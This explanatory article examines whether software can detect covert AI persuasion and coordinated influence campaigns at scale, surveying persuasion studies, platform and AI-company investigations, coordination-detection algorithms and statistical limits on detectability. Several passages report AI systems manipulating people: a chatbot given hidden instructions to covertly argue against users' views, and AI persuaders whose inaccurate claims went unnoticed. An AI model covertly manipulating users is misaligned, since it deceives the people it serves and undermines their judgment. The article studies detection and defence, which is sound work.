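# Can automated monitoring detect AI persuasion and manipulation at population scale?

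## What is monitored, who can see it, and how detectors are scored

Automated monitoring of influence uses software to read posts, account behaviour or conversations and flag the ones that look like covert attempts to sway opinion. Social media companies have used it for years to find networks of fake accounts. Conversational AI has since enlarged the task, because people who run covert campaigns can now have a chatbot write their posts, and a chatbot with millions of users could itself push a view on them without telling them. Whether software can detect any of this across a whole population depends first on what counts as manipulation, and then on who is doing the monitoring.

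### Persuasion, manipulation and covert campaigns

Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh, while manipulation bypasses or exploits their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes the two by process: a rational persuader is open about the goal, and people change their minds only if the evidence survives their own scrutiny, whereas a manipulator avoids that scrutiny by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that manipulation also tends to hide the influencer's intentions.

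The line between persuasion and manipulation is blurry in practice. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of reasons to offer her. He might charm her, make her feel guilty, or put her in a mood in which his plan looks better than it is. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), and none of them requires Irving to say anything false. Some philosophers hold that a person can manipulate another using only sound arguments. After reviewing attempts to define manipulation, *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter in a philosophical book on the subject, raises the suspicion that there may be no definition. This is a problem for anyone building a detector, because developers train detectors on, or at least test them against, examples that people have labelled, and the labellers need to agree on what they are labelling.

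Attempts to detect propaganda, one-sided messaging meant to move an audience, go back further. Researchers mostly list its techniques instead of defining it. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American group, published a list of seven in 1939. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) describes a 2019 list of eighteen that computer scientists now use, including loaded language, exaggeration and doubt. Such a list gives software specific things to look for, but honest newspaper columnists use loaded language too, so finding it doesn't show that anyone is running a campaign.

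An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives much the same definition but includes hiding intentions as well as identities. Platforms use a related term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for accounts that work together while misrepresenting who they are. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained that it is defined by conduct because most of what these campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political talk if real supporters shared it. The current policy of Facebook's parent company, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies regardless of content or ideology. For an operation to count, false identities must be central to it, and its operators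 must use adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier condition that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate, which leaves less to prove about motive.

A campaign from 2026 shows why conduct matters more than content. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that generated short comments and comic strips about rising electricity prices. The comments blamed data centres and AI for ordinary households' higher bills, and X accounts that were probably fake posted them next to links to genuine news stories about power auctions. The deception was that the operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI did not accuse the posts of getting the prices wrong, and a fact-checker would have had little to object to. Plenty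 of Americans make the same complaint sincerely. OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs the data centres, but its evidence concerns who wrote the posts, and readers can accept it without taking a side on electricity prices.

In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) sort such cases by asking whether the content lacks a genuine effort to ground its claims in evidence, whether the actors are inauthentic, whether they coordinate, and whether all this goes undisclosed. Bots that openly amplify sound public health advice are inauthentic and coordinated, but the researchers rate them as unlikely to be a strategic deception. Without the disclosure, the rating becomes "likely", even if the content is fine. The electricity campaign fits that second pattern. They also caution that a dissident under a totalitarian regime may legitimately need secrecy, and hiding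 one's name is different from pretending to be somebody else.

### How far AI can move opinion

Monitoring matters because AI systems are very good persuaders, at least in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and rated the stance again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did.

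The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human writing speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, while professional canvassers raised them by less than 7 pence. The AI's effect on attitudes faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants the researchers reached again five to ten months later.

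The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied to them, so monitoring can't rely on the targets to report inaccurate claims. Inaccurate claims also persuaded about as well as accurate ones, so filtering out falsehoods would not eliminate the persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people who came for help with something else. They built their own chatbot service and had registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups. The first kept the ordinary chatbot for eight more weeks. The second got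 a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The third kept the ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, had a single conversation in which it openly argued against their position.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

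The effect was small mostly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw the message, even after the researchers added features to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the sentences that named it ran to a median of 54 words. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people who did get the message moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity isn't the whole explanation.

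I

t would be a mistake to read this as an all-clear. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train a model to persuade, and they note that even small effects could matter in a close election. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would be easier to notice. Users noticed something even here: they rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the ordinary one. For a monitor the weak version is the harder target, since about 97 in every 100 of these conversations contained nothing to find.

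### Who can see what

A social media platform has the fullest record of how accounts behave. It holds every post, public or not, along with the devices, network addresses and login times behind them, so it can notice that thirty supposedly unrelated accounts share one phone. It has no record of who or what drafted the text, and little of what the same people do on other sites. Operators plan around the platform's records. The group behind the electricity posts had ChatGPT edit a work report on Facebook, and OpenAI found that the report advised keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that the platform would not detect coordination.

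That detail came to light only because an AI company can read what its users type. OpenAI saw operators write prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for comments in the voices of Americans, and connect through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Malkamäki and colleagues observe that outsiders usually can't verify intent directly and have to gather indirect evidence. A prompt that asks for a fake persona is close to direct evidence of intent.

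But a company can monitor only the use of its own models. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts from Russia that were promoting a supposed expert institute based in Israel. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. Of 36 that its investigators sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, and OpenAI could not determine how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. Operators can also use another company's model or run one themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. When operators run a model on their own computers, no AI company has a log of its use.

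Outside researchers work with whatever public posts they can collect and cannot see logins or prompts. OpenAI is in roughly this position when it looks at X. In a second Chinese campaign, it connected two sets of accounts partly because both had quoted the same post within a few hours, and because the accounts quoting it were all new and had few or no followers. That evidence is decent but circumstantial. Researchers have an advantage with chatbots because they can question them. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts over time and watch for answers that become more politicised.

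Monitoring can also happen on the receiving end. Software on a person's own device, or an assistant that works for them, could read private messages and chatbot conversations that researchers will never collect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* takes this approach, with an interface meant to expose a language model's manipulative tactics to the person using it. But such software has only one person's conversations to analyze, so if a chatbot slips the same 54 words to a million people, each instance looks like a passing remark.

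### From a signal to a ban

Suppose forty accounts created in the same month all quote the same obscure post within three hours. Software combines this overlap with other signals, such as shared devices or similar wording, into a score for each account, say from 0 to 1. It flags accounts whose scores pass a threshold the company has chosen.

Choosing the threshold means deciding which mistakes to tolerate. In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the harms as asymmetric: a missed campaign can keep growing, while a wrongful flag erodes users' trust. No formula determines how to weigh one harm against the other.

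A flag of this kind is usually a reason for people to investigate. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, pairs automated classifiers with a threat intelligence team, and OpenAI has its own investigations team, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Meta lists coordinated inauthentic behaviour among the violations it can enforce against only with additional information or context. In the example, a reviewer would want to know whether the forty accounts belong to a covert operation or to a fan club that agreed to promote a song. Work also passes from investigators to automated systems. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes expert investigations that find new behaviour alongside large-scale detection that keeps bad actors off its services.

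If the reviewer confirms an operation, Meta removes the fake accounts, pages and groups directly involved, but it may leave up real communities that the operators had infiltrated. For lesser deceptions, such as buying fake engagement, Gleicher listed milder steps, including warnings and showing the posts to fewer people.

### How detectors are scored

To score a detector, researchers need ground truth, meaning labels that identify which accounts belong to a covert operation. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts belong to one, and the other 950 are organic, meaning they belong to none. The detector flags 60 accounts, 40 of them correctly.

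| | In the operation | Organic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation, 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of the operation's accounts that the detector flagged, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of organic accounts that it flagged, 20 out of 950, or 2.1%, though those 20 make up a third of all flagged accounts.

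Plain accuracy, the share of all accounts that the detector classified correctly, is 97% here, only two percentage points higher than the 95% a detector would score if it never flagged anyone.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector can't get a high F1 by flagging everyone. With 100% recall and 10% precision, F1 is 0.18.

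All of these figures depend on the threshold. With a threshold low enough to flag 100 accounts, the detector might catch 45 of the 50. Recall would rise to 90%, precision would fall to 45%, and 55 organic accounts would be wrongly flagged. To judge the scores independently of any threshold, researchers use measures based on the whole ranking from most to least suspicious.

The most common is AUC, short for area under the curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. AUC equals the probability that the detector ranks a random account from the operation above a random organic one. The table's 50 operation accounts and 950 organic accounts make 47,500 such pairs, and the AUC is the share that the detector puts in the right order. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

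To compute average precision, one goes down the ranking from the top, notes the precision so far at each account that belongs to the operation, and averages these values. Suppose there are ten accounts, and the two operation accounts rank first and fourth. Precision is 1 out of 1 at the first and 2 out of 4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75. The AUC is 0.875, because 14 of the 16 pairs of one operation account and one organic account are in the right order. If each of the eight organic accounts is replaced with ten identical copies, the AUC stays at 0.875, but average precision falls to about 0.55, because a reviewer working down the list would now have to clear 20 organic accounts before reaching the second operation account, instead of two.

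## Finding accounts that act together

An account in a covert campaign can look ordinary when a reviewer reads it alone. But the operators usually need many accounts to push the same links and slogans, often within the same hour, and coordination detectors search for the pattern this leaves across accounts. These detectors don't have to judge whether any post is true, and most use only data on public actions, so researchers outside the platforms can run them too.

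### From posts to a network

Most of these detectors record what each account did and when, score how similar each pair of accounts is, connect the most similar pairs in a network, and then extract the tightly connected groups. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) record each action as an account, a time, a type of action (such as sharing a link or using a hashtag) and the particular link or hashtag. Here are the times at which five invented accounts shared three links on the same day.

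| | Petition | Blog post | News story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9:00 | 14:05 | 18:20 |
| Ben | 9:05 | 14:00 | 18:40 |
| Cal | 9:10 | 14:10 | 19:00 |
| Dee | – | – | 18:00 |
| Eve | – | – | 18:05 |

The simplest score counts the links two accounts have in common, which gives three for Ana and Ben and one for Dee and Eve. Iannucci and colleagues refine the count. A shared link adds less to the score if the two accounts posted it far apart in time, and less if many other accounts posted it too, because thousands of strangers will share a big news story. For accounts u and v the score is

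w(u, v) = Σ e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

The sum runs over the links both accounts shared. Δt is the time between their posts, n is the number of accounts that shared the link, and β sets how quickly a link's contribution falls as Δt grows.

Suppose β halves the contribution every five minutes. Ana and Ben shared the petition five minutes apart, and three accounts shared it, so it adds 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 to their score. The blog post also adds 0.25. The news story adds about 0.016, because Ana and Ben posted it 20 minutes apart and all five accounts shared it. Their total is 0.52. Ben and Cal get 0.39, Ana and Cal 0.38, Dee and Eve 0.125, and no other pair gets more than about 0.03.

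If the analyst keeps only ties above 0.2, the network consists of Ana, Ben and Cal, all tied to one another. A cut-off of 0.1 adds Dee and Eve, who did nothing except share the same news story five minutes apart.

Finding groups among a million accounts requires an algorithm that looks for sets of accounts with stronger ties to one another than to everyone else. The usual algorithms always divide a network into groups, even if every account acted independently, so researchers increasingly check a group against a null model, a statistical description of how independent accounts would behave. Accounts can also coordinate for innocent reasons, so Iannucci and colleagues leave it to a human analyst to tell a malicious group from a grassroots one.

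The procedure works with many kinds of behaviour. In 2021 Diogo Pacheco and colleagues built such networks from traces that accounts shared, such as an identical sequence of hashtags on the same day. In 2024 Luca Luceri and colleagues combined five kinds of trace, linking two accounts if they were similar on any one of them. But merging traces this way lets operators hide a real signal under random activity of another kind.

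Iannucci and colleagues therefore put hashtags, retweets, mentions and links in four separate layers. Each layer has its own β, since people retweet within minutes but may take up a hashtag over days. The researchers choose the β that makes the groups in that layer stand out most clearly, which requires no labelled examples. An algorithm then searches for groups across all four layers. In simulations with 6 coordinating accounts and 40 ordinary ones, the method found exactly the right group almost every time. It failed only when it had a single layer to work with and the coordinating accounts took turns being active, which led it to split them into two groups.

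### Twenty methods on 26 real operations

Real campaigns are much harder to detect. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) provides a test set that several research groups now use. It covers 26 campaigns that Twitter removed and attributed to 16 state actors, together with control accounts that used the same hashtags on the same dates. The data include each campaign account's whole timeline, even posts unrelated to the campaign, such as those a person wrote before operators hijacked the account. The 26 campaigns aren't fully independent. Twitter suggests in its documentation merging some of them, such as three of the Iranian ones, which would leave 21.

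Iannucci and colleagues ran 20 methods on these campaigns, including five versions of their own. Some methods look for accounts that retweet a post within seconds. Others look for accounts that post near-identical text or use the same hashtags within five minutes of one another. When a method returned many groups, they scored the group that best matched the labelled accounts.

The method that looks for synchronised hashtags had the best median F1, at 0.39. A detector that caught a quarter of an operation's accounts and wrongly flagged none would score about the same. Even 0.39 overstates how well the method would work in practice, because an analyst facing a new campaign has no labels to show which group best matches the operation.

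The methods fail in different ways. Matching near-identical text caught 83% of the accounts in an Ecuadorian operation, but only 13% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the operation. The layered network ranked first on a measure that rewards large groups with few innocent members, but it tends to split an operation into pieces. In the campaign from the United Arab Emirates, every account in its best group belonged to the operation, but the group included only 3% of the operation's accounts. A method that relies on one kind of behaviour also depends on the operators' habits, and the one that counts shared retweets failed on the Iranian campaigns.

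A newer method, from *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026), does better. It tests whether each pair of accounts acts closer together in time than chance would explain, then searches for a block of accounts with high scores. Its median F1 was 0.62 using only retweets of the same post, but at best 0.40 across all seven kinds of action tested. The researchers also gave the method the number of accounts to look for, which nobody knows when a campaign is new.

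### Combining weak clues

Accounts in a campaign share more than timing. In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) mark accounts that have no profile description, have posted fewer than 100 tweets, average more than 100 tweets a day, use unusual posting software, or post text that also appears many times elsewhere. These clues are too weak to accuse anyone, since plenty of real people get one of the marks. Their software then picks out the 40 hashtags with the most unusual concentrations of marked accounts.

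Next, it assumes that every account belongs to one of four hidden groups, a large one of ordinary users and three small ones that may be coordinating. Each group has its own rates of marks and hashtags. The software estimates those rates and each account's probability of belonging to each group. It is "unsupervised," meaning it does this without any labels.

In one of the Chinese campaigns studied, about Xinjiang, 98% of the accounts had no profile description, compared with 21% of other accounts, and 93% used the hashtag #xinjiang, compared with 12%. If these two clues are independent within each group, having both multiplies the odds that an account belongs to the campaign by about 36 (0.98/0.21 × 0.93/0.12). Campaign accounts were only about 0.3% of the accounts discussing Xinjiang, so an account with both clues still has only about a 10% chance of being one of them. Further clues can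 raise that chance much higher.

Smith and colleagues mixed the tweets of known campaigns into a far larger number of ordinary tweets on four topics, with up to 970,000 accounts per topic. The area under the precision-recall curve, essentially average precision, was 0.90 for Xinjiang, 0.63 for Hong Kong, 0.31 for Donald Trump and Joe Biden in October 2020, and 0.13 for Black Lives Matter in June 2016. A random ranking would score between 0.0005 and 0.003, so even the worst result is a large improvement. In the journal version (2025), the method also beat two earlier unsupervised methods on all four topics.

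The spread between topics is a concern because an analyst with a new topic can't tell in advance how well the model will work on it. Even a version trained on the labels scored only 0.49 on the two hardest topics, so better guesses about the groups wouldn't have fixed everything, because the clues themselves were poor. Results also varied from run to run, and the researchers had to average 20 to 40 runs per topic.

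### Learning from known operations

Supervised detectors learn from accounts that someone has already labelled. *IOHunter* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph neural network, a program that classifies each account from its own features and those of the accounts it is tied to. The ties come from a coordination network built from five kinds of trace, as in earlier work by Luceri's group. A language model produces a numerical summary of each account's posts, and the program blends this with a code for the account's number of ties. It then updates each account's summary twice with its neighbours' summaries, so accounts two ties away can affect the result. The output is a probability that the account belongs to an operation.

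In tests on Twitter operations from six countries, the method averaged a macro-F1 of 96.4 out of 100, compared with 87.8 for the best method from Luceri's 2024 work. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for operation accounts and the F1 score for innocent ones.

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) models how each account behaves and ignores ties between accounts. It describes a Reddit user's situation as one of 12 states, such as having just received a reply that disagrees, and the user's next move as one of six actions, such as starting a thread, replying or waiting. The account's behavioural policy is the probability of each action in each state, which gives a table of 72 numbers that a classifier can take as input.

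The positive examples were 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts posing as Americans. The policies gave a median macro-F1 of 94.9, compared with 91.2 for a classifier based on the text of the posts. After only three actions the gap was wider, at 91.4 to 74.2, because the Russian accounts often began by starting several threads in a row, while ordinary newcomers tended to reply to other people. However, half the accounts in each test were Russian, compared with fewer than 1% in the full data, which inflates precision.

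Other detectors rely on narrower signs. *IO-X* (Shafin, Siddique and Carbunar, 2026) aims to detect and attribute operations on X that duplicate content. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) uses changes in an account's behaviour.

### Why trained detectors score so much higher

Labels and text do help, but the gap between 96.4 and 0.39 exaggerates how much, because the two numbers measure different things. The 96.4 is a macro-F1 score, which partly reflects how well a detector recognises innocent accounts, and that is easy when nearly everyone is innocent. In the Chinese data, where 3.3% of accounts belonged to the operation, a detector that never flagged anyone would score 49.

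The tests are also easier. Minici and colleagues drew their training and test accounts from the same operations, so the program could learn one team's habits and then recognise that team's other accounts. They also tried training on five countries and testing on the sixth:

| Country | Share of accounts in the operation | Macro-F1, country included in training | Macro-F1, country left out |
|---|---|---|---|
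| UAE | 35.7% | 98.8 | 83.9 |
| Cuba | 2.3% | 98.9 | 89.9 |
| Russia | 38.4% | 92.3 | 79.8 |
| Venezuela | 10.6% | 99.1 | 91.0 |
| Iran | 32.2% | 96.6 | 72.8 |
| China | 3.3% | 92.9 | 58.1 |

The average falls from 96.4 to 79.3, and the result for China is not far above the 49 for flagging nobody. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) goes further and states that supervised methods "cannot detect new, unseen" operations. That seems too strong, given the scores of about 90 for Cuba and Venezuela. But all six datasets come from one platform and use control accounts chosen in the same way, so even the data for the country left out partly resembled the training data.

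Operations differ a lot, even when the same people run them. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) contrasts the 3,841 Internet Research Agency accounts that Twitter identified after the 2016 American election with a 16-account network, linked to the same agency, that pushed pro-Russian views in the Central African Republic. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) finds that a score built to separate one operation from ordinary Twitter users can rank a different operation above the one it was built to detect. Such a score may still help spot odd behaviour, but it doesn't identify who is behind it.

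Random splits also make the test easier. Minici and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of accounts to training, 20% to tuning and 20% to testing. Accounts that one team created in the same week can therefore end up in both the training and test sets, and a test account's neighbours in the network are often accounts whose labels were used in training. Splitting the data by date would imitate a platform's task, which is to use last month's labels to find next month's accounts.

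Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä noticed that their method worked best with the simplest models of chance, even though these ignore people's daily rhythms and the way many people react to one popular post, which should have made the method less accurate. They suspect this happened because the data covers the two groups of accounts differently. The control accounts, which were not part of the operation, have at most 100 posts each, all from the dates of the operation, while the operation accounts have their full timelines. Two posts a minute apart look far more unusual between accounts with years of recorded activity than between accounts with a few days of it. A detector can use this difference to separate the two groups without detecting coordination.

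Leaving out innocent accounts altogether is worse. Earlier studies had suggested that states coordinated their operations with one another, but the statistical evidence for this disappeared when Valeria Pantè and colleagues added innocent accounts for comparison in 2025.

Finally, the labels come from platform takedowns, so they cover only operations that a platform caught and chose to disclose. Operations that hid well are either missing from the data or labeled as innocent accounts. As Smith and colleagues point out, a detector that correctly flags one of these mislabeled accounts is scored as making an error, so low precision may partly reflect Twitter's misses. Recall is biased upward, because it is measured only on accounts that had already been found.

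Outsiders can't easily check the labels either. Schneider and colleagues consistently misclassified three of the 99 Russian-linked accounts as ordinary users, and found no clear sign of a state campaign when they read the accounts' posts. Reddit may have mislabeled them, or it may have had private evidence such as network addresses.

New labeled data has become harder to get. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta recalls that Twitter used to remove covert foreign accounts and give the data to outside researchers, and that this cooperation collapsed within months of Elon Musk's takeover. Researchers still test new detectors largely on the older campaigns, whose operators mostly had no chatbot to write their posts.

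## How small or quiet a campaign can be and still be detectable

Takedown data can't show how many campaigns went unnoticed. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, by Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, calculates which campaigns would be impossible to detect, given the number of accounts involved, how closely they act together, and how many ordinary accounts surround them. The paper compares the results with the 26 Twitter operations.

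### Turning timing into a score

Suppose Ana and Ben repost the same message four minutes apart. Whether that is suspicious depends on how often two unconnected people would do the same. To estimate this, the researchers' software creates 100 random versions in which both accounts still repost the message but at randomly redrawn times, then counts the versions with a gap of four minutes or less. If there are two, the p-value is (2 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.03. This estimates the probability of a gap at least that short if Ana and Ben acted independently.

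When a pair shares several items, the software combines the p-values with Fisher's method, which multiplies them and calculates how often independent accounts would get a product that small. Two items at 0.03 each give a combined p-value of about 0.007. Unlike many earlier detectors, the software doesn't need someone to decide in advance whether "close together" means ten seconds or ten minutes.

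The rule for redrawing the times is the null model. The researchers tried four:

| Null model | Where an account's redrawn times come from |
|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Anywhere in the period when any account took this kind of action |
| Uniform-account | Anywhere in the account's own active period |
| Account-activity | The same date, at an hour typical of that account on that weekday |
| Item-virality | The times at which any account acted on that item |

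Two people who usually post around 2 a.m. look synchronised under the uniform models but not under the account-activity model, because their redrawn times also fall in the small hours. Two fans who repost a singer's announcement within a minute of its release look synchronised under every model except the item-virality model. None of the four models corrects for both an account's posting habits and an item's popularity.

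A null model can also randomize what accounts shared instead of when they shared it. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compares the overlap between two accounts with the overlap expected if both had picked items at random, with popular items picked more often. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had equally similar hashtags, at about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a detector with a fixed similarity cut-off would treat them alike. But one pair had posted little, and fewer than 1 in 100 random pairs with the same activity were as similar. The other pair was very active, and more than 90 in 100 comparable random pairs were as similar.

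### A raised block in a large table

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä convert each pair's p-value into a score:

score = −ln(p) − 1

For accounts that act independently, this score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A p-value of 0.5 gives a score of −0.3, and a p-value of 0.03 gives a score of 2.5. Pairs of accounts that never acted on the same item get 0.

An analyst can put each pair's score in a table with all n accounts along both the rows and the columns. If k of the accounts belong to a campaign and are listed first, the k-by-k block in the top left corner will contain raised scores. Their average, μ, is the campaign's signal strength. A loud campaign, whose accounts repost each other within seconds, has a high μ, while a quiet one that staggers its posts has a μ near 0. In practice, the analyst sees the accounts in no useful order and has to work out whether the table contains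 such a block. Statisticians call this the planted submatrix problem and had studied it for years before anyone applied it to covert campaigns.

Under the account-activity model, the average μ in the real operations was 0.73. At that value, with the distribution of p-values that the researchers assume, about 18% of a campaign's pairs would have a p-value below 0.05, compared with 5% of ordinary pairs. Each pair is weak evidence, so a detector has to combine evidence from many pairs.

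### What any test could find, and what a fast test can

A campaign of 50 accounts among 10,000 contains 1,225 pairs, so the pairs' scores should add up to about 1,225μ, give or take 35. If the analyst already suspected those 50 accounts, a μ of 0.1 would be enough to make them stand out. But there are more than 10^135 ways to pick 50 accounts from 10,000, and some innocent groups will have high totals by luck, so an analyst with no prior suspects can detect the campaign only if its total stands out from the highest of those.

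The researchers calculate that no test is reliable if μ is below

min{ √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)), √2 · n/k² }

Here "min" means the smaller of the two values. Below this limit, any test's probability of a false alarm and its probability of missing a campaign add up to at least 0.34, compared with 1 for a coin toss. For 50 accounts, the left-hand expression is smaller, and it contains n only inside a logarithm, so adding ordinary accounts barely changes it.

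Checking every group of 50 would take longer than the age of the universe, so practical tests take shortcuts. The sum test adds up the whole table and checks whether the total is higher than chance would explain. The spectral test computes the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that is high when the raised scores concentrate on one set of accounts. Noise alone produces an eigenvalue of about 2√n, which is 200 for 10,000 accounts, and the campaign changes it only if μ(k − 1) is above √n, or 100. At least one of these fast tests works if μ is above

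min{ √n / (k − 1), √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)) }

For a campaign of 50 accounts, the thresholds are:

| Accounts in total | No test is reliable below | Checking every group works above | The fast tests work above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 20 |

Increasing the population from 10,000 accounts to a million barely changes what is detectable in principle, but the fast tests need a signal ten times stronger. At the average μ of 0.73, they would miss the campaign of 50 accounts in either population. To be detected by these tests, a campaign would need about 140 accounts among 10,000, or about 1,370 among a million. The smallest campaign that any test could detect grows much more slowly, from 24 accounts to 40.

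This is a reason to search a narrow population, such as the accounts discussing one election, before searching a whole platform. Narrowing the search only helps if all the campaign's accounts are in that population.

Once a campaign has more than roughly n^(2/3) accounts out of n (about 460 out of 10,000), the sum test detects it about as well as any test could.

### Could a cleverer fast test close the gap?

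The main reason for doubt is a puzzle called planted clique. Among n = 10,000 people, a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone may then secretly choose k people and make them all acquainted, and the task is to tell whether this has happened. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, explain that brute force can succeed once k is somewhat above 2 log₂ n, or about 27 people here. Every known fast algorithm needs a group whose size grows in proportion to √n, which is 100 here. Their own algorithms find groups of a third of √n, and smaller fractions with more computing time, but the required size still grows in proportion to √n.

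Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2019) proved in *Universality of Computational Lower Bounds for Submatrix Detection* that a fast test for sufficiently faint blocks would also solve planted clique. Nobody has proved that planted clique is hard, but Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) trust its hardness enough to base an encryption scheme partly on it in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*. Long-standing assumptions of this kind can fail, though. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how a different one failed in October 2026.

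If the planted clique puzzle is hard, no fast test can detect a campaign of at least √n accounts far below the sum test's threshold. Among 10,000 accounts, √n is 100, so a campaign of 50 is too small for this result to apply. For campaigns that small, the proof rules out fast tests only when μ is at most on the order of 1/ln(n), which is about 0.1 here. The proof doesn't settle whether some other fast test would work when μ is between about 0.1 and 2.0.

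The threshold of 20 for a million accounts therefore applies only to two particular tests, and an even simpler test, looking for the highest score in the table, can do better. If the scores followed the assumed distribution exactly, this test would reveal 50 accounts among a million once μ reached about 4. It would work less well on real data, because one shared item can't give a pair a score above 3.6, and a pair needs many shared items to stand out from half a trillion others.

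### How the predictions compare with real operations

The researchers looked for each operation in seven kinds of action: using a hashtag, sharing a link, mentioning an account, replying to a post or an account, and reposting a post or an account. Together with a pooled case for each operation, which combined all seven, this gave 199 usable cases. In each case they estimated μ from the labelled accounts and predicted whether detection would be easy (above the fast tests' threshold), impossible (below the limit for any test) or hard (in between). They then had a spectral method pick out the most suspicious accounts. Under the account-activity model, the results were:

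| Prediction | Cases | Median F1 | Cases in which the method beat chance | Cases that contained an unusually dense group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 107 | 0.56 | 76 | 105 |
| Hard | 24 | 0.00 | 7 | 21 |
| Impossible | 51 | 0.00 | 18 | 47 |
| No measurable signal | 17 | 0.17 | 10 | 17 |

The predictions separate the cases well, though not perfectly. The method beat chance in 18 cases predicted to be impossible, and it did a little better with no measurable signal than with a weak one. This may be partly because μ is an average over the whole operation, so a tightly synchronised core can stand out even if the other accounts barely coordinate. The predictions of "hard" and "impossible" are also approximate, because the formulas assume that every pair has shared items to test, and most pairs don't.

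Detection is far from complete even in the easy cases. The 0.56 figure covers only the labelled accounts that took the kind of action in question. Measured against the entire operation, the median F1 was 0.46, and the method found only about a third of the accounts, even though the researchers had supplied the number to look for.

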